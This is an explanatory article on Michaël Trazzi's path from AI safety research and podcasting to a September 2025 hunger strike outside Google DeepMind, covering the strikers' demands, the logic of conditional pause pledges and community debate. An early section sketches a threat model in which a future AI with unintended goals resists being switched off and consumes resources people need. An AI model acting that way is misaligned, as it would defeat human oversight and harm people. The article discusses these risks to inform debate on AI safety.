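# Michaël Trazzi's move from AI safety podcasting to a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind

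## From AI safety research to podcasting and film

Michaël Trazzi is a French filmmaker and podcast host who used to research AI safety. In September 2025, aged 29, he went on hunger strike outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing powerful models if the other leading companies promised the same. Another activist, Guido Reichstadter, was already on hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic in San Francisco.

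### What AI safety researchers fear

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and especially how to keep control of systems more capable than today's. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual or economically valuable work that people can do, though definitions vary. Companies approach AGI through successive frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

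The fear that AI could cause human extinction begins with how AI systems are built. Developers train a modern system on data and then test what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be certain what goals the training has produced. If such a system became good enough to do AI research, it could help build a more capable successor, which could help build another, until one outperformed people at everything and had goals they had never managed to set. Even without malice, that system might resist being switched off or use up resources that people need to live.

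Trazzi explained his fears in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, a Business Insider essay based on a conversation with him on the fourth day of the strike. He did not believe that the models of 2025 could directly cause a catastrophe. He feared an AI that could automate its own development, and then one far better than any human at engineering viruses or other weapons. He thought it more likely than not that this stage would arrive before 2030. Every step in this argument can be disputed, and several guests on his podcast did so. But some people who build AI share the worry. Denys Sheremet, who joined Trazzi's strike in London, pointed out that Hassabis himself had signed a public statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

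### Paris and Oxford

Trazzi told Business Insider that he studied computer science and artificial intelligence in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety. His early research supports this. In August 2018, he co-wrote *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. The paper lists the Sorbonne as Trazzi's affiliation and gives a student email address for him. The field was small at the time. That May, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) covered its known problems, proposed solutions and relevant public policy in about twenty pages, and called it "emerging".

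In the paper, Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed making an AGI safer by deliberately limiting it to human ability. Programmers already did something similar for other reasons. They gave chatbots typing errors so that they would pass for people, and made video game enemies miss their first shot so that players had a chance. Trazzi and Yampolskiy collected estimates of what a human brain can do, such as storage of at most about 10^15 bits and at most about 10^17 operations per second, and proposed capping an AGI's hardware at or below such levels. Their storage limit was far below the brain estimate. They considered anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe, because a system with that much room could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia and so have all human knowledge at hand. They also suggested copying some human biases into the machine.

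The two authors admitted that a cap on hardware limits a system's speed, but that a slow system might still reason better than any person, and a clever one might rent more computing power online. The cap therefore works only if software limits already hold, and those are harder to achieve. The plan also assumes that developers will choose to build a weaker system than they could, which a company racing others has little reason to do alone.

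Trazzi says that after Paris he worked as a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford University centre that studied threats to humanity's future. The notes to one of his podcast episodes mention that he lived in Oxford, which is consistent with this, but the job itself is known only from his own account. He also worked as a machine learning engineer in France before he moved into media.

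### The Inside View

Trazzi started his podcast, *The Inside View*, in 2021. Its first guest was Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built open versions of large language models. In forecasting, taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the problem at hand rather than from how similar cases turned out. Trazzi said he wanted the podcast to be a place for people to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI. Most episodes were long interviews, often two hours or more, which he released as audio and on YouTube, many with a transcript. Radio.fr's page for the podcast lists 52 episodes, the last from August 2024.

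Trazzi also interviewed people who disagreed with him. In 2022 he spoke to Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University who thinks that AGI is not a coherent concept. In September 2023 he spent almost three hours with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, discussing Bach's disagreements with Leahy about existential risk. His next long interview that month was with Neel Nanda, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind. He had interviewed Victoria Krakovna, who worked on safety at DeepMind, in January. Trazzi therefore knew something about DeepMind's safety work two years before his hunger strike outside its office.

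Trazzi stated his own opinions most clearly in a January 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. Elmore ran the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause on frontier AI and keeps to lawful protest. Trazzi told her that he expected "something really crazy" before 2030. He said people should probably stop everything, but he wanted to know what governments could actually put in place before then, and the recent international summit on AI safety had given him little hope. He also sketched why the head of a leading lab would race. A chief executive who expects to be first can plan to use the lead for safety work at the end. With Trazzi's made-up numbers, a month of safety work might leave a 10% risk of disaster and ten months a 5% risk, so the executive could see moving fast now as a way to gain time for safety later.

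Trazzi was wary of protest. Elmore was planning a demonstration at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over its work with the Pentagon, and Trazzi said that it felt "weird" to accuse people without knowing exactly what they were doing. He doubted that even hundreds of people at the door would shame the employees if millions on Twitter were cheering their chief executive, and thought it might only make them angrier. But he also asked whether she had a specific demand, smaller than a complete pause, and whether it would help to come back every day until the company gave way. Elmore answered that even one person outside OpenAI for long enough could do some good. She said PauseAI would avoid stunts, but she could imagine another group using them, because in her experience of animal campaigning they changed what people found acceptable even when people disliked the campaigners. Trazzi did not take up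 the idea, but what he did twenty months later was close to what they had discussed.

A month later, Trazzi argued the case for AI risk himself. He had been discussing Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, every day with his friend Emil Wallner, who ran a start-up for colouring old photographs and favoured faster, open development. According to the episode notes, Trazzi recorded one of these conversations and then "proceeded to confront him about AI risk". Wallner doubted that AI could keep improving itself without diminishing returns. He then began questioning Trazzi, and they discussed what Trazzi would do as head of OpenAI and whether rival labs could cooperate.

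### The SB 1047 documentary

The podcast had mostly reached people who already cared about AI. To reach a wider audience, Trazzi began filming the story of the fight over SB 1047 in September 2024. The California bill would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models.

State Senator Scott Wiener had published a statement of intent in September 2023 and the bill in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, submit to outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.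 He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and might not cover smaller models that were just as dangerous.

A week after the film came out, Trazzi (2025), in *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary*, set down his conclusions. The labs, he found, had taken sides for reasons that were not obvious:

| Company | Position on the bill | Trazzi's explanation |
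|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Somewhere in the middle | Safety-minded employees wanted to support it; Amazon, a major investor, disliked a duty to check the identity of cloud customers |
| OpenAI | Opposed | None, though he noted that its partner Microsoft did not oppose the bill |
| xAI | Supported, through its owner Elon Musk | Musk's connection to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety |

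He gave each of these a line or two, so readers have to take the account of Anthropic's internal politics largely on trust. If the account is right, an AI company's staff can move its public position some way towards regulation, but not all the way when an investor opposes it.

Trazzi was harder on the bill's opponents. Critics had said that it would force developers to build kill switches into open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He said this claim was false when first made, and more clearly false after amendments exempted such models from the shutdown rules. But he accepted that the liability rules would have discouraged Meta from releasing models openly. He traced the opposition's talking points from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The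 order of events suggests influence without proving it, as do the conflicts of interest he listed. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company, but some of the other items were only family ties.

Trazzi saw some of the opposition to the bill as sincere rather than as lobbying. At a party celebrating the veto, he met start-up founders who were worried about open-source software. He considered some criticisms in his interviews valid but left them out because he had chosen to tell the story of the bill itself. Leonard Tang, who ran an AI testing company, wanted the law to regulate applications instead of models. The law professor Gabriel Weil thought the bill was too weak and argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

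In a post-mortem, Trazzi reported that the film took 27 weeks and cost $157,000, when he had planned for 6 weeks and $55,000. He raised about $143,000, about $14,000 less than the film cost. Donors gave $119,000 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave $20,000. He rushed a rough cut for a conference in November, using an editor and software that he later dropped, and had to redo much of the work. In January the Los Angeles wildfires affected his main editor. By February he had seven people working full time. In April he waited for distributors. The New York Times and Wired were interested, but the film did not fit their rules for publication.

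Trazzi released the 30-minute documentary on YouTube on 5 May 2025, seven months after the veto. It drew about 20,000 views there and 100,000 on X. YouTube viewers watched seven to eight minutes on average, about a quarter of the film. He concluded that he should have settled distribution first, spent more on marketing and explained at the start what AI safety is and why a viewer should care.

### Short videos, and the question of doubt

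From July 2025, Trazzi posted clips every day on TikTok and YouTube, mostly cut from other people's interviews with AI researchers and executives. Trazzi (2025) argued in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* that safety advocates had neglected short videos and were failing to reach young people. He expected the clips to persuade people through "progressive exposure", not one clip at a time. He reasoned that most people who end up working on AI safety have met the arguments several times first, and that an algorithm will keep showing those arguments to anyone who shows interest.

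In August he asked donors for $40,000 to post AI safety clips on TikTok full time for 20 weeks, until the end of the year. His proposal on Manifund, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, set a target of 6.5 to 10 million views. He got 2.6 million in the first two weeks and 2.4 million in the next two, which put him far ahead of plan. The value of those views is less clear. One clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made up nearly half of the first total, while one of Eliezer Yudkowsky warning that AI will kill everyone got 68,000 views. One commenter said that some of the most popular clips hardly touched on safety and that none asked viewers to do anything. Another, Marcus Abramovitch, thought students could do the job for a fraction of the money. Trazzi replied that few people know both AI and video editing. He had also named Alice Blair, who left university to work on AI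 safety, as the kind of young person he hoped to reach. In the comments under *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok*, Blair replied that she had never used TikTok, and Trazzi conceded that his viewers were mostly over 24.

Trazzi does not say in any of this writing that media work was not enough. His regrets about the documentary concern budget, staffing and distribution, and he still hoped to show it to lawmakers in Britain and the United States. He came closest to expressing doubt in the Elmore interview, twenty months before the strike, when he said he was not sure whether the new public attention to AI risk had brought a matching number of people into work on it. He was talking about the whole field, and he went on making films and clips. When he stopped eating in September, his Manifund plan had almost four months left.

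## The strike outside Google DeepMind and what it demanded

### Reichstadter at Anthropic

On Monday 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter put a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. He was 45 and had run a jewellery business in Florida. In April 2022 he had already fasted for about two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to demand that the mayor declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade.

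Reichstadter told Morgan (2026) that he first worried about very powerful AI in college, and that the launch of ChatGPT made the worry concrete. He came to San Francisco to act on it in 2024, according to Morgan, though Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, gives the year as 2022. Through PauseAI he met Sam Kirchner, who shared his interest in civil disobedience. PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law, so the two men started Stop AI, whose members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Police had arrested Reichstadter for chaining the doors shut, and he was awaiting trial when he began to fast. He had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes and was striking independently, though Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) still describes him as the group's founder.

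He wanted much more than a pause. In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, he said Stop AI was founded on the principle that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is too dangerous ever to build. PauseAI, by contrast, says nobody should build it until they can do so safely.

The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) lists three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. None of these demands depended on what other companies did, so Anthropic was to stop even if OpenAI and Google carried on. Reichstadter left a letter for Amodei with the lobby's security guard on the first day and said he would stay until Amodei agreed to meet him. Reichstadter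 did not object to all AI, and told Business Insider that "very limited systems" could do great things without the same risks.

Reichstadter's model was the American civil rights movement. In the *Day 16* interview he recalled the children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, where he said 5,000 schoolchildren were arrested. He believed the march had changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. The comparison supports mass protest better than it supports his own, because Birmingham involved thousands of marchers and a national government that could pass a law, while he was one man asking a company to give up its main business.

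### The strike in London

Trazzi began his own strike outside DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square at the end of that week, most likely on Friday 5 September. According to Business Insider, his protest had lasted three days when Reichstadter's reached a week, on Sunday 7 September. Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's announcement on Saturday 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

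Denys Sheremet flew from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. The San Francisco Standard reported that the two men started together on about 6 or 7 September, but Sheremet's announcement describes a strike that Trazzi had already begun. Business Insider counted only two strikers, one in each city, which also suggests that Sheremet arrived slightly later. Sheremet said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

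Trazzi had written online that he thought the strikes were relatively safe, given how long they had lasted so far. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. He fasted for six or seven days if he started on the 5th, depending on whether the first day counts, and a day less if he started on the 6th. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi mistakenly dates the strike to September 2024, a year too early.

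Sheremet continued his strike without him. On Saturday 13 September he spoke to Reichstadter by video while a reporter listened. Reichstadter told him the biblical story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. If Sheremet kept to his plan, his strike ended by late September.

Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, at the end of September. Morgan and The San Francisco Standard both say he started on 1 September, and the Standard adds that he ate his last dinner on 31 August. Some other reports imply that he started on 2 September. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* calls the second Tuesday his eighth day, and Zhou's report of a ninth day carries a photograph from 10 September. These reporters may have counted only completed days.

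### Trazzi's reasons

Trazzi's announcement follows Reichstadter's closely, often word for word. He too wrote that there was an emergency, that companies were racing towards more powerful AI and that experts had warned of the danger. But he left out Reichstadter's claim that people were already using these systems to inflict serious harm on society.

The omission fits his beliefs. In his Business Insider essay, Trazzi said the AI systems of 2019 were not particularly dangerous because they did not lie or deceive and could not do real harm on their own. By 2025 he thought models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were approaching AGI, but the catastrophe he feared was from future AI that could automate AI research. To show how fast this might happen, he pointed to *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario in which the United States and China race to build AGI.

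On this view, the time to stop is before the dangerous system exists, when there is no damage to point to. That made Trazzi's case harder to make to a passer-by than Reichstadter's. His case also depended on the forecast that AI will soon automate its own development, and readers who doubt that have little reason to accept the rest.

Trazzi had already made this forecast in January 2024, when he told Holly Elmore that he expected something drastic before 2030. He was wary of protests outside AI companies at the time, so the changes in AI he described explain his alarm better than they explain the hunger strike. His other statements are more useful for understanding the strike. He told Business Insider that people's actions did not match the gravity of what they were talking about, and that the strike was about "aligning actions with beliefs". *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell,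 2025), which summarises a Telegraph article, reports that all three strikers thought earlier protests had not gone far enough.

Reichstadter's example also influenced Trazzi, who wrote on the forum LessWrong during the strike that he probably would not have been outside DeepMind without it. He was there partly to support Reichstadter, which felt to him like "helping an ally". He rejected the suggestion that he felt powerless, and said it was empowering to state openly what he thought DeepMind should do. Reichstadter's action seems to have been the immediate cause of Trazzi's strike, giving him a way to act on fears he had held for some time.

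Before he began his own strike, Trazzi had also defended Reichstadter's choice to target Anthropic. He agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that, at first glance, it made more sense to protest against the most reckless one. But he thought a hunger striker would cause more debate inside a company whose employees cared about safety, and he cited the pressure Anthropic's staff had put on it over SB 1047. He also thought Amodei would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly, having presented himself as the lab chief who had done most to warn the public about AI. And he considered a meeting with the leadership much more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where Stop AI's earlier protests had already caused trouble. He expected the strike to spread to other labs, and within days he began his own outside Google DeepMind.

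Hassabis had signed the public statement on extinction risk, and Trazzi thought his request was reasonable given what Hassabis had said about safety. But if only the cautious companies, which are the most likely to listen, give way to pressure, their less cautious rivals gain, so Trazzi worded his demand to avoid this.

### What he asked Hassabis to say

In his announcement, Trazzi first called on DeepMind's management, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race. He then made a narrower request for a conditional pause, asking Hassabis to declare publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major lab agreed to stop as well. The San Francisco Standard reported that Reichstadter was asking for the same thing, but his demand had no such condition.

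Trazzi's theory was that public pressure would lead one chief executive to make the promise, and that others would then make it too. He told Business Insider that public promises from enough of these leaders would produce "global coordination around a pause".

He did not always describe the promise in the same way:

| Where he made the request | What DeepMind would stop | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
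| His announcement | Developing frontier models | All the other major AI companies agree to stop |
| Business Insider's news report | Releasing frontier models | The other frontier labs also stop releasing them |
| His Business Insider essay | Releasing another frontier model | The other leading AI companies agree to the same |

The difference between development and release matters because a lab that stops releasing models can still train them and use them for its own research. Trazzi was most afraid of AI that automates AI research, so a ban on releases alone would leave that danger in place. It could even hide the danger, because outsiders would no longer see how capable the newest models were. A halt to development would be harder to verify, since someone would have to check what happens inside the company, whereas anyone can see whether it has released a model. Of the two versions of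 the demand, the written announcement is the one that matches Trazzi's fears, and he may have used "release" loosely in conversation.

It also matters what triggers each lab's promise to stop. If every lab promises to stop once the others *have stopped*, they could all keep their word and carry on for ever, each waiting for the rest. If they promise to stop once the others *agree* to stop, the pause can start as soon as every lab has promised. The news report's wording allows the deadlock, while the announcement and the essay avoid it.

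None of the versions of the demand specifies which companies it covers. In the essay, Trazzi named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as leaders whose commitments would make restraint possible. Adding Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs would make a pause more effective but much less likely, since any one of them could prevent it by refusing.

### Why the promise is cheap, and when it would work

A simple example with two labs shows the logic. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that lab.

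| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both labs are racing today, so each gets 1. If Lab A stops unconditionally, as Reichstadter asked of Anthropic, it falls to 0 unless B stops as well. A conditional promise to pause cannot leave A worse off, as long as A can tell what B is doing. If B refuses, A keeps racing and still gets 1. If B makes the same promise, both pause and get 3.

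With these numbers, both labs prefer a joint pause, and the only obstacle is that each may doubt the other will pause. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If A puts the chance at 30%, it races. A public promise from B could raise A's estimate above the threshold. Trazzi's plan works best in this case, and neither company has to sacrifice anything.

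Suppose the only change is that a lab that races while the other pauses gets 4 instead of 2, because it wins the whole market or a decisive technical lead. A then does better by racing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Both labs can announce a pause and then secretly break it, which puts them back at 1 each. A lab that keeps its promise while the other cheats gets 0, so keeping it is no longer safe.

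Inspection could change this. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other lab to resume racing, the cheat gets only 1. If the probability of that is *q*, cheating is worth an average of 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, against 3 for keeping the promise. Cheating is worse than keeping the promise once *q* is above one third. Real inspectors might need to do better than that, because a lab they caught late could keep some of its lead.

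The chief executives' beliefs partly determine which set of numbers is closer to the truth. Executives who think that winning the race would probably kill everyone, including the winner, have little reason to cheat, but those who expect to win and then use the lead for safety work, like the one Trazzi had sketched in his interview with Elmore, may have a strong reason. So Trazzi's demand makes most sense if lab leaders share most or all of his view of the danger. Hassabis's signature on the extinction statement was some evidence that he did, but signing it had not required him to give anything up.

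The promise would also have had drawbacks for Hassabis that the table leaves out. He would have conceded that the race was dangerous enough to stop, and his investors, staff and rivals might all have held that against him. These drawbacks are still small compared with those of stopping alone. One critic on LessWrong objected that the promise required so little of him, arguing that the other companies would never all agree to stop without orders from the US government.

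A week before Trazzi began his strike, PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) had already called on DeepMind to honour its existing AI safety commitments, with the support of 63 British parliamentarians. One of them, Baroness Kidron, said that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to know who has tested a model. A lack of transparency would be a bigger problem during a pause, because a company would have more to gain by hiding its work.

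Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 the labs wanted government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals. Some suggested an international deal like those on nuclear arms, partly because of the long-standing fear that a pause would help China. Trazzi's condition had dealt with the problem of stopping alone. His request neither mentioned inspections nor ruled them out, and a set of public promises might have been a first step towards negotiating inspections.

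### How the companies and their staff responded

Neither Hassabis nor Amodei publicly answered the strikers during the protests. Business Insider asked both companies for comment and got no immediate reply. DeepMind gave The Verge a general statement that safety, security and responsible governance were top priorities, but it did not take up Trazzi's request. Morgan's later claim that neither company had responded at all is therefore slightly too strong. Months later, at Davos, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone else paused too.

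Trazzi described a warmer response from the companies' employees. He wrote during the strike that many people on the street had supported him, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony, and he later said he had received internal support at DeepMind. These are his own accounts, and employees who stop to talk to a hunger striker are more likely than their colleagues to sympathise with him, so the conversations are weak evidence of opinion inside the company. But they were part of what he had hoped for when he argued for protesting at labs whose staff already worried about safety.

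Reichstadter never got the meeting he had asked for. When he ended his strike, he also expressed anger at governments, calling them "corrupt and inept" and accusing them of protecting the companies.

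## How the AI safety community argued about the strike

Some of the sharpest criticism of the hunger strikes came from people who shared the strikers' fear of extinction. They argued on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Much of the argument took place during the strikes.

### Samin's case and Trazzi's answer

Mikhail Samin wrote the most detailed criticism, on LessWrong. He considered himself part of the strikers' movement and thought large social movements could achieve a great deal through protest, but he objected to this tactic. He wrote that a hunger strike can be very powerful when it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. He thought these strikes did not meet that standard because no AI company would realistically grant such demands to a few outsiders.

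He also expected the strikes to do harm. He argued that a hunger strike shows how strongly someone feels about a danger without explaining why the danger is real, so people who do not already see AI as an emergency may decide that the cause belongs to extremists. He added that the American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely. He did not want martyrs either, because he thought people who eat and sleep well can do more for the cause. He accused the strikers of "vibe-protesting", meaning that they had chosen an action because it felt right. He wanted them to start from a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an action should lead to the intended result. He had talked to Reichstadter before the first strike and had not heard a convincing one.

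Trazzi replied during his strike that most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter, and Samin agreed. Trazzi thought DeepMind could grant his own request. On publicity, he pointed out that he was in Britain, that Business Insider had already run two pieces and that he had given three interviews in the past 24 hours. He denied acting on vibes and invited Samin to discuss his reasoning outside the DeepMind office. He said he was watching his health and that medics at King's Cross were willing to help quickly in an emergency, but he fainted within a week of starting.

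Trazzi also defended Reichstadter by arguing that even if the first strike had been reckless, people should judge it by its consequences, which included the strike in London. This argument works only if the London strike did some good, and people disagreed about whether it had.

Another commenter thought Samin had been unfair to suggest that the strikers had not thought for five minutes. Hours before starting his strike, Trazzi had posted a comment explaining why Anthropic was a better target than OpenAI, which showed some thought about strategy. Samin replied that he had meant the remark as advice to future protesters. But he also said the reasons in Trazzi's comment were obvious and did not amount to a careful plan.

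### Whether the threat was empty

Before Trazzi started, one critic told him in person that DeepMind should ignore him if he was not willing to die, and should still ignore him if he did die. The critic argued that his death would make the world worse because he could contribute more alive. The critic did not expect Trazzi to starve himself to serious harm, and thought this made the threat empty.

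The objection is incomplete, as a simple model shows. Suppose the company puts the chance that the striker comes to serious harm at *p*, the resulting damage to its reputation at *D*, and the cost of bad publicity and staff unrest, whether or not the striker is harmed, at *A*. If giving in would avoid both costs, the company gains by doing so when *pD* + *A* is greater than *C*, the cost of granting the demand, which should include the risk of encouraging more hunger strikes.

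Sheremet's announced limit of one to three weeks made death very unlikely, and the critic said that nobody could take his strike as a threat to starve to death. That left only the pressure from embarrassment and discussion among employees, which was tiny compared with Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic give up its main business. Trazzi demanded much less, so this pressure had at least some chance of being enough. His strike makes more sense as an attempt to create that pressure than as a threat to die.

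Earlier hunger strikers had the advantage of uncertainty. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, an outline of research on prison fasts, treats each strike as a sequence of moves in which either the prisoner or the authorities can back down. In the vast majority of cases, one side did. A striker can therefore have leverage without dying, as long as the authorities do not know who will give way first. Trazzi had named no end date, and Samin asked him how long he planned to go on, but Sheremet had given up that uncertainty at the start.

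According to the critic who had spoken to him, Trazzi thought that his strike might lead other people to strike too. Sheremet's arrival supported this. Another commenter objected that if the recruits are also unwilling to die, the threat is still empty, and if they are willing, the first striker has drawn them into a greater risk than he accepts himself. This objection is strong if the aim is to force a company to act. It is weaker if more strikers simply bring more publicity, though the recruits still face the medical risk.

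Some commenters asked whether anyone should risk death for the cause. One was willing to die for even a fairly small reduction in the risk of extinction and called the arithmetic trivial. Samin agreed in principle but said that people who think they face this choice are usually wrong. The arithmetic also leaves out what the person could have done by staying alive. Another commenter wanted a firm rule against sacrificing one's life, because so many people have died uselessly for their causes. This commenter also feared that suicidal people would use AI risk to justify their deaths instead of getting help.

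### Whether a hunger strike needs a villain

Trazzi said he had never presented Hassabis as a villain. Samin replied that a hunger strike was therefore the wrong tactic, because it works by making the target look bad for refusing.

Someone asked whether any protest can avoid casting its target as a villain. Protesters always imply that the target is doing something wrong, and accusing it of risking human extinction seems to make it a villain. One answer was that most protests attack a decision, whereas a hunger strike presents the target as someone who will let a person suffer or die. On this view, the tactic makes the dispute personal even if the striker words the demand politely.

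Another commenter had no objection to calling AI executives evil if they were in fact pursuing status and profit and believing whatever was comfortable, when they ought to be seriously checking whether their company was building something that would kill everyone. The commenter thought this less likely to be true of Hassabis and Amodei than of other chief executives, but did not dismiss it. The reply was that a hunger strike is poor evidence for such a charge. Someone else suggested that, at most, an executive who says nothing while people starve outside looks unfeeling.

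Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, part of an activists' handbook, supports both men to some degree. It describes the tactic as a way to force a powerful target to concede, which is close to Samin's account, but also as one whose personal risk can make the strikers and their cause more credible. Trazzi could hope for that credibility while treating Hassabis as a reasonable man who had not yet made a reasonable promise, but he could not control how the public would see a chief executive who ignored him.

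### Attention or persuasion

Several defenders of the strikes cared less about the demands than about publicity. One said that extinction risk from AI needed to enter the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable to discuss, and that a hunger strike might help. Another suggested a rough test for public campaigning: whether it gets attention, whether the attention is generally positive, and whether the campaigner is lying or breaking the law.

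Samin accepted that a hunger strike can attract attention but thought it sent the wrong message. The public needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, whereas a hunger strike mainly shows that somebody is frightened. Another objection was that cranks get attention too. The AI safety movement differs from them in having sound arguments and predictions that come true, so its campaigns should present those and mobilise existing support.

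The online reaction was mixed, and both sides could cite it. In a LessWrong comment, Reuben Adams wrote that the strikes had produced some good coverage but that the comments on X and Reddit were "mostly pretty dire". He feared the strikes had strengthened the impression that AI risk was a fringe concern. He still guessed that they had done more good than harm, partly because they showed others that they could demonstrate in public, which could matter later if the situation became more alarming. Few readers leave comments, so comments are an unreliable guide to what most readers thought.

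The companies' employees were a smaller but perhaps more important audience. Trazzi reported on Twitter that he had talked to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, a researcher there, who was vaguely sympathetic. One commenter viewed the strike more favourably after reading this. A sceptic doubted that it had changed anyone's mind, since some people at DeepMind were already even more pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky and worked there anyway. But the sceptic conceded that the strike might prompt such employees to talk to their colleagues, one of the effects Trazzi wanted.

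The critic who had warned Trazzi in person thought the strike had worked as a publicity stunt, but worried that it would make AI protest as a whole look more like Stop AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, in her 2024 interview with Trazzi, had thought that another group's stunts might help. The two views are compatible, since a stunt can make moderate campaigners look reasonable to some people while others lump them together with the strikers.

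### A clever request or a useless one

Samin thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that every other major AI company would agree to stop unless the US government told it to. Hassabis's promise would therefore never take effect and would only make DeepMind's position known. Samin asked why Trazzi did not demand that the company call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

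One commenter was sceptical of the hunger strikes but called the request that DeepMind promise to halt if every other company did "a very smart move". The commenter argued that DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, because the other companies would refuse, and that the campaign for a pause would win a major publicity victory. Someone replied that such a promise achieves nothing if the other companies will not halt.

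Both sides were describing the same conditional promise, but they disagreed about how far one chief executive could influence the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four other companies must agree and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that all four agree is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, so the promise is easy to make and unlikely to stop anything. But Trazzi expected one promise to make the next easier. If Hassabis's statement raised each company's chance to 90%, the chance that all four would agree would be about 66%.

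One commenter suggested that once any chief executive answered the strikers, those who stayed silent would look worse. A sceptic offered to bet against this, doubting that a reply from Hassabis would make Amodei look particularly bad, but conceded that such a reply might lead a journalist to ask Amodei the same question.

Samin's alternative has a clear advantage over promises between companies, because a government can force an unwilling company to stop. It would also have put DeepMind at little disadvantage, since its competitors would have been bound by the same rule. Its weakness is that a company can call for government action in vague terms and then oppose particular bills, whereas Trazzi's request would have committed Hassabis to a stated condition. Trazzi could have asked for both. The labs later wanted government-backed guidance on a slowdown, which fits Samin's view that promises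 between companies would not be enough.

### Self-harm and imitation

The harshest response was a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post about Reichstadter. The commenter had no good rule for telling legitimate protest from "delusional self-harm", but thought this strike was closer to the latter. They argued that a hunger strike can coerce its target or draw public attention. They thought coercion was out of the question here, and attention was unlikely because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and Anthropic was not even the best-known company involved. They expected the strike to reach mostly people who already agreed, and thought it might really serve to show loyalty to other radicals. Because they saw so little to gain, they worried that attention within the community would encourage others to starve themselves, and reported the post to the moderators so fewer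 people would see it.

Trazzi followed Reichstadter's example within a week, and Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard reported that Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met Reichstadter at a protest about three months earlier, joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic and said she might begin her own hunger strike. She was worried about jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use. Adams wrote his comment to someone who was livestreaming a hunger strike partly out of curiosity, with no concrete demand, while promoting a YouTube channel. He guessed that this would persuade almost nobody.

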